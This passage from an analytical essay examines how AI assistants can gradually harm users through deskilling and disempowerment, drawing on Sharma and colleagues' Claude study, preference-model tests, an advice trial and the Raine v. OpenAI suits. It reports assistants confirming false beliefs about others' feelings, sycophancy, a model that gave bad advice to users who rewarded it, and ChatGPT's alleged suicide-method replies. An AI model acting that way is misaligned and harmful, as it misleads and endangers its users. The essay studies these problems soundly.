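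In the model, if she could foresee all this and discounted future output at 10% a year, she would hand over an eighth of her work to AI instead of half. Her output would still end up 1.6% below where it began, but she would accept that because the gains come first. This far-sighted plan is worth 10.16 years of full-skill output to her, compared with 10 for working without AI and 8.75 for the day-by-day rule.

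Caosun and Aral prove that, in general, a worker who controls her own use of AI and foresees the consequences never ends up worse off than with no AI. They call a deployment that leaves a worker worse off over her lifetime an *augmentation trap*. In their account, this usually happens because someone else decides how much she uses AI. In one example, a manager who expects to stay three years has the worker hand over 26% of her work, whereas the worker, with a ten-year horizon, would have chosen 14%. The manager benefits from the early gains, but the worker is left less skilled. A programmer who considers only today's output in effect makes the same short-sighted choice for herself, as does a student who chooses the chatbot that got her through tonight's homework.

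It is hard for anyone to foresee the full effects of relying on AI. Even an hour later, the Turkish students couldn't tell that they had learned less. People may misjudge even the daily gain, since *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that AI help can make a task feel shorter because it takes less effort.

The model also predicts that beginners can fare much worse than experts. When the AI's contribution depends little on the worker's skill, less skilled workers gain more from it, use it more and lose practice faster. With one set of parameter values, workers who start below about a third of their potential lose all their skill, while those who start above it reach their full potential.

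These results depend on the model's assumptions. Caosun and Aral chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. They assume that using AI always reduces skill on balance, which rules out cases such as a student who learns by reading the AI's explanation. They also leave out new skills. For example, a programmer who writes less code may get better at designing systems. The model explains how individually reasonable choices could lead to a loss, but it does not estimate how many people are in that position.

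### When a lost skill is a harm

Losing a skill doesn't necessarily harm a person. A driver who has followed GPS for years may no longer be able to find her way across her own city. When GPS fails, she notices at once because the screen freezes or the route is plainly wrong, and she usually just arrives late. If she fully understood what had happened to her sense of direction, she would probably keep using GPS, so by the standard set out earlier she would be unharmed.

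The same loss would be serious for a mountain-rescue volunteer, who may need to navigate without a signal and would have no time to relearn how. It would also matter to someone who loved knowing her city and never meant to give that up. She might not notice the loss until a friend asked her for directions.

Unlike the driver, a doctor who checks an AI's findings needs her skill even when the machine is working normally. Suppose the AI misses 10 of every 100 growths and the doctor, looking for herself, misses a fifth of those. Together they miss 2. If her skill declines and she misses two-fifths, they miss 4, twice as many, though the AI hasn't changed. This assumes that the growths the AI misses are no harder for her to see than others, which is probably too generous. Nothing alerts her to the extra two, since an overlooked growth looks the same to her as a healthy bowel.

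Those mistakes harm the patient. The earlier standard depends on what the user herself would judge on reflection, and a doctor might decide that she is happy with an easier job. Her judgement would settle whether the AI had harmed her, but her patients could still have been harmed. A lost or missing skill is therefore a harm if the person or somebody who depends on her still needs it and she can't regain it in time, or if she would on reflection have wanted to keep it for its own sake. The nursing student meets the first condition once she works on a ward where she has to catch a wrong dose.

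### Whether better AI makes the skills obsolete

One could reply that most of these skills are becoming obsolete. Few people can still use a slide rule, and people don't generally call that deskilling. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives historical examples. Two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that using calculators improved students' skills in operations and problem-solving. Plato complained that writing would weaken memory, but few people now think literacy made humanity less intelligent.

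The arithmetic can also support this reply. If the AI in the colonoscopy example improves until it misses only 2 growths in 100, the less skilled doctor and the AI together miss fewer than one, which is fewer than the skilled doctor missed with the old system. In the programmer's case, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 leads her to hand over everything. Her skill falls to zero and her output settles at twice its original level. Her employer might not keep paying her, but her lost skill no longer matters much to the work itself. Anyone who thinks AI will soon be reliable at a task has good reason not to worry about people forgetting how to do it.

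A student can give a chatbot a whole word problem, whereas with a calculator they still have to work out which sum to do. This matters most for skills that people need in order to learn other things. Liu and colleagues point out that a student who never masters fractions can't go on to algebra, even though a machine can do fractions perfectly. A ten-year-old may also need to learn long division, although an adult who already understands algebra can safely forget it.

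The reply is also weak for the skills used to supervise AI, at least until the AI no longer needs supervision. Denton and colleagues point out that reliance on AI can erode these skills. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* adds that the people who are now best at directing these tools spent their careers developing that judgement without them. If it takes ten years to train a specialist, a hospital has to decide now whether it will need one in 2036. Training specialists who turn out to be unnecessary would waste money, but a shortage would be much harder to put right.

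Progress in AI also doesn't replace a skill that someone values for itself, such as playing the piano or reading a difficult book in the original language. And persistence isn't tied to any one task, so no tool can make it obsolete. People need it for whatever they still have to do themselves, which for Ruth includes an awkward conversation with her partner.

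## Handing over judgement and decisions

Suppose Ruth finally decides to have that conversation and asks the assistant to write the opening message. It writes three warm sentences, and she sends them unchanged. If the message tells her partner she is happy with how things are, and she isn't, then sending it doesn't fit what she cares about, even though she hasn't lost the ability to write to him herself.

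Sharma and colleagues call this *situational disempowerment*. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions are inconsistent with her values. A conversation with an assistant is disempowering to the extent that it moves her in any of these directions. The researchers define values as principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences.

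They use the example of a man deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead him to believe that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. Or he might know the facts and care about the forest, but the conversation might pressure him, without his noticing, to put economic needs first. Or he might understand the facts and hold to his values, but be short of time and submit an AI-drafted public comment that doesn't reflect his position. The same could happen to someone who favours the project. The definition doesn't depend on what ought to happen to the forest, so an assistant that replaced his values with better ones would still be disempowering him.

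Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these distortions. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls access to prescriptions and shapes what patients believe about their health. Every visit therefore has this potential, but the doctor disempowers a patient only by acting against what she considers to be in her interest. An assistant that tells Ruth her partner is definitely just tired creates potential for a false belief, even if he is just tired and her belief is therefore true.

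The researchers call disempowerment *actualised* when a conversation also contains signs that it has happened, such as the user regretting a message or acting on a false belief.

### Deference and loss of judgement

*Deference* means accepting someone else's judgement in place of one's own, and it is often sensible. Sharma and colleagues note that children defer to their parents and that adults sometimes choose to hand over authority. They count deference as disempowerment only if it leads to one of the three distortions. They apply the same test to changes in behaviour, which most technology aims to produce, and to the loss of a skill.

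Counting how often people follow an AI assistant's advice can't show whether they have given up their own judgement. A man who defers to his accountant on how to file his taxes keeps his judgement if he chose her for good reasons, would notice if her advice became strange, and could go elsewhere. He might follow just as much of her advice if he could no longer tell good advice from bad, or had stopped asking whether it suited him.

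People have decent reasons to defer to an AI system. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared advice from language models with top-voted advice on Reddit and ranked the models' advice higher overall. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 3,793 British and American adults faced choices designed to provoke common errors, such as sticking with a bad plan because of the money or effort already put into it. AI advice could reduce these errors, depending on the error and how the researchers had designed the AI.

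People can defer to an AI and still use their own judgement. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when it came with bad justifications. This judgement offers less protection against a false claim that comes with a good argument.

Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study seem to have gone well beyond deference. They consulted Claude before almost every action, asking, for example, whether to shower or eat first, and some wrote that they couldn't think for themselves. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employed two of the researchers when the paper came out, says in its summary of the study that users asked Claude to decide and it did, and stresses that they weren't passively manipulated.

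### One week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential in the remaining 110,233 conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

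For beliefs, "mild" could mean that Claude let a minor factual error pass, "moderate" that it endorsed a questionable belief, and "severe" that it confirmed a delusion or made something up. For value judgements and actions, the scale ran from users occasionally asking for Claude's opinion to users systematically leaving moral judgements or decisions to it. Role-play didn't count as a distortion of beliefs if the user knew it was role-play.

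The table combines rates from the paper and from Anthropic's summary:

| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common of the severe categories, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations each day.

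The overall rates are low partly because so many people use Claude for programming, where the problem is rare. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development.

Ruth's conversations fall in the riskiest category and resemble a common pattern within it. When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, the subject was most often what another person thought or felt. The risk usually came from Claude agreeing with the user or giving far too precise an answer about something nobody could know, and much less often from inventing facts. In one group of conversations, users described glances, emoji and the timing of texts, and Claude told them with great confidence, sometimes in percentages, whether the other person loved them, without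 suggesting that they ask that person.

In most conversations with potential for false beliefs, that potential grew as the user built on each confirmation. With value judgements and actions, it usually stayed about the same. People came back to ask another question about the same quarrel or to get the next message to send.

### How far to trust the rates

To check Opus 4.5's ratings, a person labelled 50 English-language conversations on seven scales, giving 350 labels. These covered the three kinds of potential and four *amplifying factors*, which the researchers thought might make disempowerment more likely: treating Claude as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and being in a vulnerable state. Opus 4.5 matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, though on a four-level scale one level can be the difference between moderate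 and severe.

Labelling 50 conversations is a reasonable check on common ratings but a weak one on rare ratings. About 1,140 conversations received the severe rating for beliefs. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to one in 200 of the conversations it read, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and a sample of 50 couldn't reveal such a low error rate. The method also misses cases, since the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential in a separate test. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

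The figures for actualised disempowerment are probably too low, because they include only people who revealed it in the same conversation. Some users wrote that they had sent a message Claude drafted and instantly regretted it, or that the message "wasn't me". Someone who regrets such a message a month later has no reason to go back and tell Claude. Judging from the published counts, about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential for false beliefs contained signs that the user had adopted one, compared with about one in fifty for actions.

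The lack of detected cases involving value judgements is hard to interpret, because people can adopt someone else's moral view without noticing. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the two-week experiment mentioned earlier, found that participants were unaware the chatbot was trying to persuade them and that the shift in their moral judgements grew over the two weeks. The experiment had only 53 participants, and the researchers had told the chatbot to persuade them, so it shows that unnoticed shifts are possible but not that ordinary assistants cause them.

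### The rise during 2025

Sharma and colleagues studied trends in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary conversations. They sampled about 564,000 from October 2024 to November 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, shortly before, but they can't fully explain the increase, because the rate rose over several months instead of jumping at their release. People were also rating more conversations on personal subjects, where the risk is higher, but that can't fully explain it either, because the rate rose within those subjects too.

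The sample itself may have changed. As models improve, users have fewer broken answers to complain about, so personal conversations make up more of what they rate. Users may also have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings. Signs of vulnerability increased more than any other amplifying factor, which fits both possibilities. Sharma and colleagues think several of these causes probably contributed to the rise.

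### How users rated these conversations

The same ratings allow a direct look at whether people like being disempowered. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, for all three kinds of distortion. Where there were signs that disempowerment had actually happened, the result depended on the kind:

| Conversations with | Share of thumbs-up |
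|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs of an action at odds with the user's values | Well below average |

Cases the classifier flagged as actualised distortion of value judgements also scored well below average, but the researchers had found no confirmed example to check the classifier against.

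The low ratings for actions aren't surprising, because the classifier detected expressions of regret, and someone who has just written that she regrets sending a message is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The results for beliefs are more worrying, because a false belief feels true to the person who holds it, and most of these users went on believing. Developers who train on thumbs ratings can therefore learn from mistakes that users notice, but the training also rewards responses that lead users to false beliefs, as long as the users still hold them. If Ruth wrongly believes that her partner is content, for example, she gives a thumbs-up because she is relieved.

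This doesn't establish that users prefer disempowering answers. They saw no alternative, so they might have rated a less disempowering reply even higher. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and the user may have liked something else about it.

Timing could also explain part of the gap. The share of thumbs-up across all rated conversations rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while disempowerment potential became more common. Conversations with that potential therefore came disproportionately from later months, when ratings were higher overall. Their thumbs-up rate would tend to exceed the 79.8% average for the whole period even if users in any given month liked them no more than other conversations.

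Sharma and colleagues also found that in months when mental health made up more of the rated conversations, a larger share of mental health conversations had disempowerment potential (a correlation of 0.92). They consider whether this reflects a preference for such conversations, but the finding has a similar problem, since any two quantities that both rise over 14 months will be strongly correlated.

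### What a preference model rewards

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would reward disempowering answers. Like Shapira and colleagues, they used *best-of-N sampling*, in which the preference model picks the highest-scoring of N answers. A larger N means stronger selection, so the results suggest what training on those scores would encourage.

Sharma and colleagues had a model invent 3,600 conversations and kept 360 that were especially likely to elicit a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus 4.5 judged which answers supported a distortion. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, was about the size of Sonnet 4.5.

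For comparison, the researchers included one imaginary preference model that always avoids disempowering answers and another that always chooses them. Suppose half of the answers to a prompt are disempowering, so $p = 0.5$. With $N = 4$, the chance that the selected answer is disempowering is

$$p^N = 6\% \text{ (always avoids)}, \qquad 1-(1-p)^N = 94\% \text{ (always chooses)}$$

If a preference model's scores were unrelated to disempowerment, the share of disempowering answers would stay at 50% as N grew. With the real preference model, the share stayed close to 50%.

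This result is less worrying than the one for thumbs ratings, since training against this preference model shouldn't make the problem much worse. But the training shouldn't remove the problem either, so an assistant that starts out too willing to take over people's decisions will probably stay that way. An unchanged average can also hide opposite effects on different prompts, as Shapira and colleagues found for agreement with false beliefs.

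The published examples leave some doubt about what the test measures. In one, a user with a report due at 5 pm hasn't eaten by 1 pm and asks the assistant to just decide for them. In one answer, the assistant tells the user to stop, eat something immediately, take ten minutes off and then work for 45 minutes. In the other, it also advises eating and then returning to the report, but adds that the user knows their own situation better and asks what sounds more doable. Opus classed only the more commanding answer as disempowering, and the preference model scored that answer 0.98 points higher. By the formula given at the start, about 73% of raters would choose it.

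Those raters might be right. A tired person who asks someone else to choose between lunch and a report is handing over a small decision about the next hour, and another question could be unhelpful. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader was noisy, and that it sometimes graded answers with identical advice differently depending on whether they included a phrase such as "but you know best". That phrase would do little to help someone who had stopped using her own judgement. Cases in which an assistant decides whether someone should leave her husband are more serious, and the average over 360 prompts doesn't show how the preference model scored them.

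### Following advice from GPT-4o

Transcripts can't show what people do after a conversation. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, that followed people up. The 2,302 adults who took part in July 2025 were broadly representative of the UK population. Each chose health, careers or relationships as a subject and answered some questions about it. Most then discussed a problem of their own with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a comparison group talked to it for the same time about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% returned to report what they had done and how they felt.

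Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. In the hobby group, which also got plenty of advice from GPT-4o, 59.5% said the same. The trial had eight versions of the personal conversation, which differed in how strongly the instructions stressed safety, how concrete the advice was and whether the model had the user's personal details. Only the personal details made a reliable difference, raising the share who said they had followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

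People were about as willing to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues think this suggests that people don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences.

That would be a loss of judgement if the advice were bad, but almost none of it was. An automated filter trained on experts' ratings checked every reply and replaced any that looked harmful. Manual review later found that only 0.09% of GPT-4o's replies were potentially harmful. It is sensible to follow advice to see a doctor about a serious health problem, and the high stakes are a reason to do it. To find out whether people can tell when to refuse advice, researchers would have to vary its quality, as Landes and colleagues did with the justifications for it.

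"Followed" may also overstate GPT-4o's influence. People reported their own behaviour, and some may have been planning to ring the doctor or update their CV anyway. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured a decision directly. Participants made a real donation decision after talking to an AI adviser or another person, or after getting no advice. They judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, yet donations didn't differ between the groups. A donation depends on settled views about generosity, so it may be harder to shift than a plan for a job application.

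### What no change in well-being implies about harm

Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, social life and other matters into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 points lower than those who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up, they scored 0.02 points lower (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). If the score has a standard deviation of about one, as such scores usually do, this interval includes only small average effects in either direction.

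Three-quarters of these people said they had acted on an AI system's advice about their health, work or relationships, and on average they were no worse off a few weeks later than people who had chatted about gardening or films. This is evidence against the claim that a high rate of following advice is harmful in itself.

The trial doesn't show that AI advice is useless, because both groups talked to GPT-4o, just about different subjects. No group got advice from a friend or went without advice. People who followed the advice reported better well-being than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group, so this may only mean that people who are ready to make changes feel better.

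An average can also miss a rare harm. In every group, about 6–8% of people got noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression or anxiety. That is about 115–155 of the roughly 1,950 people who received personal advice and came back. If the advice had seriously harmed one person in 500, it would have added about four people to that number, far too few to detect. Severe disempowerment potential was rarer than one in 500 in the Claude study, and the trial's filter and single session made it even less likely there.

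Well-being is also a different outcome from disempowerment. A man can wrongly conclude that his colleagues are plotting against him, resign, and report feeling much better. The questionnaires didn't cover whether participants' beliefs were true or whether they still stood by what they had done. If Ruth had taken part, she would probably have reported at three weeks that she had followed the advice and felt calmer.

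Two or three weeks is too short for many decisions to pay off or go wrong, which limits the evidence of benefit as much as the evidence of harm. Investment decisions are a clear example. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most of the general-purpose AI tools in one study recommended more cautious portfolios than professional advisers did, with little reduction in long-term volatility. Following the tools' advice could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years, although human advisers' fees would offset much of the difference. An investor would have no reason to regret such advice after three weeks, and might not realise what it had cost her even after 20 years.

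## Whether gradual harm is a distinct alignment problem

An investor who follows slightly too cautious advice for twenty years can lose a lot of money without ever getting a recommendation that a reviewer would have called wrong. Denton and colleagues would treat slow losses of this kind as partly a failure of *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want or what is good for them. A sceptic could accept that the losses are real and class them with the side effects of any useful product. The argument for treating gradual harm as an alignment problem of its own has four premises:

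1. An aligned assistant serves its users' interests as well as their instructions.
2. An assistant can satisfy every request and pass every check on a single answer, and still leave a user worse off.
3. The objective that developers use in training helps to cause this.
4. Checks on single answers can't reliably find or correct it.

If all four premises are true, gradual harm is an alignment problem distinct from the problem of discrete harmful acts. But someone can reject one premise and keep the others. For example, if training has nothing to do with the harm, an assistant may still be failing its users, but developers have less reason to look for the cause in its training.

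### Whether an aligned assistant has to serve interests

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, defined alignment more narrowly on the podcast AXRP (2021). A system has *intent alignment* if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". This definition concerns the system's aims, not how much it knows. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it sincerely believes she wants apples. Learning that she prefers oranges would make it more useful but not more aligned.

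By this definition Ruth's assistant may well be aligned. It is trying to give her what she wants, but it has no information about how ninety evenings of reassurance have affected her, because nobody collected any. The fault then lies in the product, or in the company that released it without finding out. There is some reason to distinguish bad aims from poor information, because they need different remedies. An assistant with good aims and poor information may only need to learn more about its user.

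But the verdict depends on what the assistant is trying to do. If training on approval produced a system that aims at approval, and would go on reassuring Ruth even if it knew that she would be better off talking to her partner, that system is misaligned by Christiano's definition too. The reward alone doesn't show which case applies, because a system doesn't always aim at what it was selected for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but most people don't try to have as many as possible. The assistant that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users gave bad advice only to the users who rewarded it, which looks more like aiming at approval than like an honest mistake.

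It is also unclear whose wants count. Suppose a company wants more return visits, and its assistant gets them by being very easy to talk to. The assistant does what its operator wants and has no hidden goal. If alignment means being able to point a system at any target and verify that it isn't pursuing a different one, this is a success, and choosing a good target is a separate task for ethics or politics. That position is consistent, and the ability it describes is worth having, because a good target is no use to a developer who can't get the system to pursue it. But someone still chooses the target, how to measure it and over what period, and an assistant can follow all of those choices while gradually harming its user.

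The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who also worked on the paper about socioaffective alignment, listed six possible targets of alignment in 2020. They lead to different verdicts on Ruth's assistant:

| What the system is aligned with | Is nightly reassurance aligned? |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | Yes, she asked for it |
| Her intentions, meaning what she meant by the request | Probably, if reassurance is what she was after |
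| Her revealed preferences | Yes, she keeps coming back |
| Her informed preferences | Not if she would object once she knew its effects |
| Her interests or well-being | Not if the habit is bad for her |
| Moral values | Depends partly on what it does to her partner and sister |

Whether an aligned assistant serves its users' interests therefore depends on what it is aligned to. Gabriel proposed looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, but this doesn't settle the matter for one user and one habit.

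Developers' promises are a better guide here than the meaning of the word "alignment". OpenAI has said that it judges ChatGPT by whether people did what they came to do, and after the sycophantic update it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. A company that makes such promises can't reasonably say its assistant is working as intended if it leaves regular users worse off. This argument is much weaker for a company that openly sells entertainment.

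### Whether serving intentions can use up a person's options

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, criticise intent alignment more directly. They argue that a truthful system with no hidden aims and exact knowledge of its user's values can still harm her, because its recommendations can change what she wants.

They define a person's agency at time $t$ as the total value of the goals open to her:

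$$F_t = \sum_i f(g_{i,t})$$

Here $f$ scores each goal $g_i$ by what it would add to her long-term well-being and by how able she is to achieve it. With a plain total, a large gain in one goal can make up for the loss of several others. Mitelut and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying the score of any goal that has declined by a penalty factor, $\zeta$. With invented scores for the options Ruth has when she wants to confide in someone, and $\zeta = 0.5$, the two totals point in opposite directions:

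| Option | First evening | Third month |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 2 | 6 |
| Her partner | 5 | 3 |
| Her sister | 4 | 3 |
| Plain total | 11 | 12 |
| Total with the penalty | 11 | 9 |

Mitelut and colleagues propose that a system maximise the user's expected approval plus a penalised total of this kind. The total also covers other people affected by the system's actions. If the penalty were severe enough, no amount of approval could compensate for a lost option. Finding the scores is the hard part. They concede that the calculation takes a lot of computing power, and suggest checking a system's actions against basic human rights as a practical start.

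They illustrate the danger with a simulated person who chooses repeatedly among four options that are equally rewarding in the long run. When the values of the options drift at random, she keeps choosing all four over 10,000 steps. They then add an AI adviser that recommends whichever option it expects her to value most and slightly raises that option's value. Each increase is only 1/200 the size of the random influence, but one option gradually displaces the others.

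Such small nudges can matter because they add up when they all go in the same direction, while random steps mostly cancel out. By a rough calculation, 10,000 random steps of about one unit typically move a value about 100 units from where it started, and 10,000 nudges of 1/200 of a unit in one direction move it 50. The simulated person also collects more reward than she did without the adviser, so a company that tracked her reward would think the adviser was helping.

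The simulation is very simple, and its result largely follows from having the adviser strengthen whichever option is already ahead. Since the options were equally good, losing three of them harms her only if having a choice is valuable in itself. Mitelut and colleagues also limit their claim to superhuman systems and say they are not describing how to make language models helpful.

A defender of intent alignment could reply that people want to keep their options, so a system trying to do what they want would protect those options. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that agency needs its own term in the objective, because people may not notice its loss and so won't rate a system lower for it. That seems right at least some of the time, since the people whose attitudes shifted when they used biased autocomplete mostly didn't notice. This argument counts against relying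 on what users intend at each moment, but less against an assistant that tries to do what they would want with better information.

### How far training is to blame

The trials described earlier support the premise that a satisfied user can end up worse off. The clearest example is the French experiment, in which people enjoyed daily AI conversations and became lonelier. The trials are weaker evidence that this happens when every answer would pass review, because the researchers mostly didn't review every answer. The chatbot that lowered Turkish students' exam scores got about half the problems wrong, so a reviewer would have objected to many of its answers.

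Training's role in causing the harm is more doubtful. Many people watch more television than they would like to, even though nobody trains televisions on their ratings. If a television can displace an evening with friends, an assistant might displace Ruth's sister simply by being available at midnight. However, broadcasters renew programmes that draw viewers and cancel those that don't, which is also selection on revealed preference, though much slower and not tailored to each viewer.

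Junk food is a closer comparison. A manufacturer that gives tasters two versions of a crisp and keeps the one they prefer is doing almost what a developer does when it collects preference data. The tasters judge after a mouthful, so the results don't include the effects on their health ten years later. People don't call a crisp misaligned, but unlike an assistant, a crisp doesn't act on anyone's behalf. Ruth asks the assistant what she should do, and could even ask whether she is using it too much. Training affects whether the reply points her towards her partner or back to the assistant. So it makes sense to talk about alignment for an assistant and not for a snack, even if the same commercial pressure shaped both.

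Determining whether training caused a particular harm requires comparing the assistant with one trained differently. The comparison may show little difference in lost skills, since any assistant that gives correct answers replaces practice. It would probably show a larger difference in dissatisfaction with other people, which was greater after people used a sycophantic model than after they used a neutral one. Training therefore probably causes some gradual harms but not all of them.

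It is much safer to claim only that the training objective fails to correct the harm because the harm never appears in the data. This weaker claim is enough for most purposes. Failing to correct a harm is a flaw even if the objective didn't cause it, just as a doctor fails her patients if she never asks whether their prescriptions worked.

An economist might object that users know what they are doing. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that even an addiction can be rational, because someone may foresee that a habit will grow and have worse effects later, and still judge it worthwhile. If Ruth has made that judgement with a fair idea of the consequences, she hasn't come to harm by the standard used here, and her ratings were good guidance for the developers. The objection also implies that competition should help, since people who can foresee the effects will choose assistants that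 serve them well over time.

Both parts of the objection depend on foresight, and people can misjudge such effects even afterwards, as the Turkish students did. If Ruth's preferences change along the way, she may also judge the harm differently when she experiences it in June than she did when she accepted it in March.

### The same answers to two hundred people or to one

Suppose an assistant writes 200 reassuring replies to people whose partners have been sending short messages. In one case, 200 people each ask once, feel better and get on with their evening, and none of them comes to harm. In the other, Ruth asks 200 times in separate conversations, gets the same replies word for word, and comes to harm when she stops talking to her partner.

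A check that covers only one question and its answer must give the same verdicts in both cases. Passing the replies would miss the harm to Ruth, but blocking them would deny 200 people a harmless comfort. A cleverer reviewer wouldn't help, because the difference between the cases isn't in the text she reads.

The example assumes that the harm depends on repetition, which isn't true of every harm. If each reply did 0.05 points of damage to whoever received it, the total would be 10 points in both cases, though it would be harder to notice when spread across 200 people. If instead the first twenty replies to any one person are harmless and each later one does 0.05 points of damage, the 200 people lose nothing and Ruth loses 9 points. Reassurance could plausibly work like this, since putting off a conversation for one evening does very little harm, and so could homework help. But a false belief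 about a medicine may do all its damage the first time.

Derek Parfit provides the best reply to the example. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that very slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No torturer makes any victim feel noticeably worse, but together they cause agony. Parfit argues that each torturer acts wrongly, and that people should ask whether an act belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. By that reasoning, Ruth's later reassurances are also harmful acts, though very small ones, and better checks on each act might be enough.

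One way to improve the checks is to measure smaller effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$ in a randomised experiment, researchers need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group. Suppose 200 replies together have an effect of 0.2, small by convention, and each contributes equally. Researchers could detect the combined effect with about 400 people per group. To detect the effect of a single reply, 0.001, they would need about 16 million. The largest AI companies have that many users, but they would also have to persuade them to report how their lives were going. And if the harm begins only with the twenty-first reply, an experiment that gives each person a single reply will find nothing however many people take part.

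A more promising improvement is to include the person's history in the check. "You have asked me this every night since March. Have you asked him?" would be an odd answer to Ruth's first question but a good answer to her ninetieth. Assistants with memory could make this possible, though with some loss of privacy. A reviewer could then fault each reply by itself, as Parfit's argument suggests.

This largely answers the claim that checks on single acts can't work, but only by considering the whole series. Parfit's question also requires looking at the whole series, because nobody can otherwise tell whether an act belongs to a harmful set. Even a complete record of Ruth's conversations doesn't include her sister's unanswered calls, or show whether people who ask ninety times usually end up worse off, which somebody would have to learn by following users over time. The premise is therefore true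 of checks that cover only one conversation and nothing that happens afterwards, but not of every possible check on an act.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at 16. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, began to confide suicidal thoughts to it in November, and withdrew from his family as the conversations continued. They also allege that its humanlike language and false empathy led users to become emotionally attached to it. If their account is right, he grew more dependent on ChatGPT over the months before his death.

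But the Raines also describe discrete harmful acts. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about methods of suicide and discouraged him from telling his parents how he felt. Any competent reviewer would have stopped such replies. According to the Raines, OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and the company did nothing. If that is true, checks on single messages did detect the danger, so the case is poor evidence that such checks can't work.

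Dependence could still have contributed. Someone who has come to trust one confidant more than his family may give more weight to what that confidant says next, so gradual harm can make a single bad reply more dangerous.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the chatbot directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. The referrals were good answers individually, but counting good or bad answers doesn't show whether the conversations as a whole moved him towards other people or away from them. His earlier suicidal thoughts raise a difficulty common to claims of gradual harm. A court has to judge what would have happened to one person without the conversations, and it has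 no comparison group.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate the case with eleven others against OpenAI. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the request and the Raines' side opposed it, and it paused all twelve cases until the group had its own trial judge. The plaintiffs who made the request allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in ways that fostered psychological dependence, including its memory for intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, insistence on prolonging conversations and constant availability. These are general features of ChatGPT rather than particular replies. By suing over the design of a product, the plaintiffs can treat that design as the wrongful act and don't have to trace the whole injury to one reply.

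*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the organisation behind four more suits, filed on 14 October, expected them to join the existing group of cases. Eight state attorneys general announced separate suits the same day, mainly accusing OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. The attorneys general cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. These claims, like the Raines', are allegations.

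### An old problem with a longer delay

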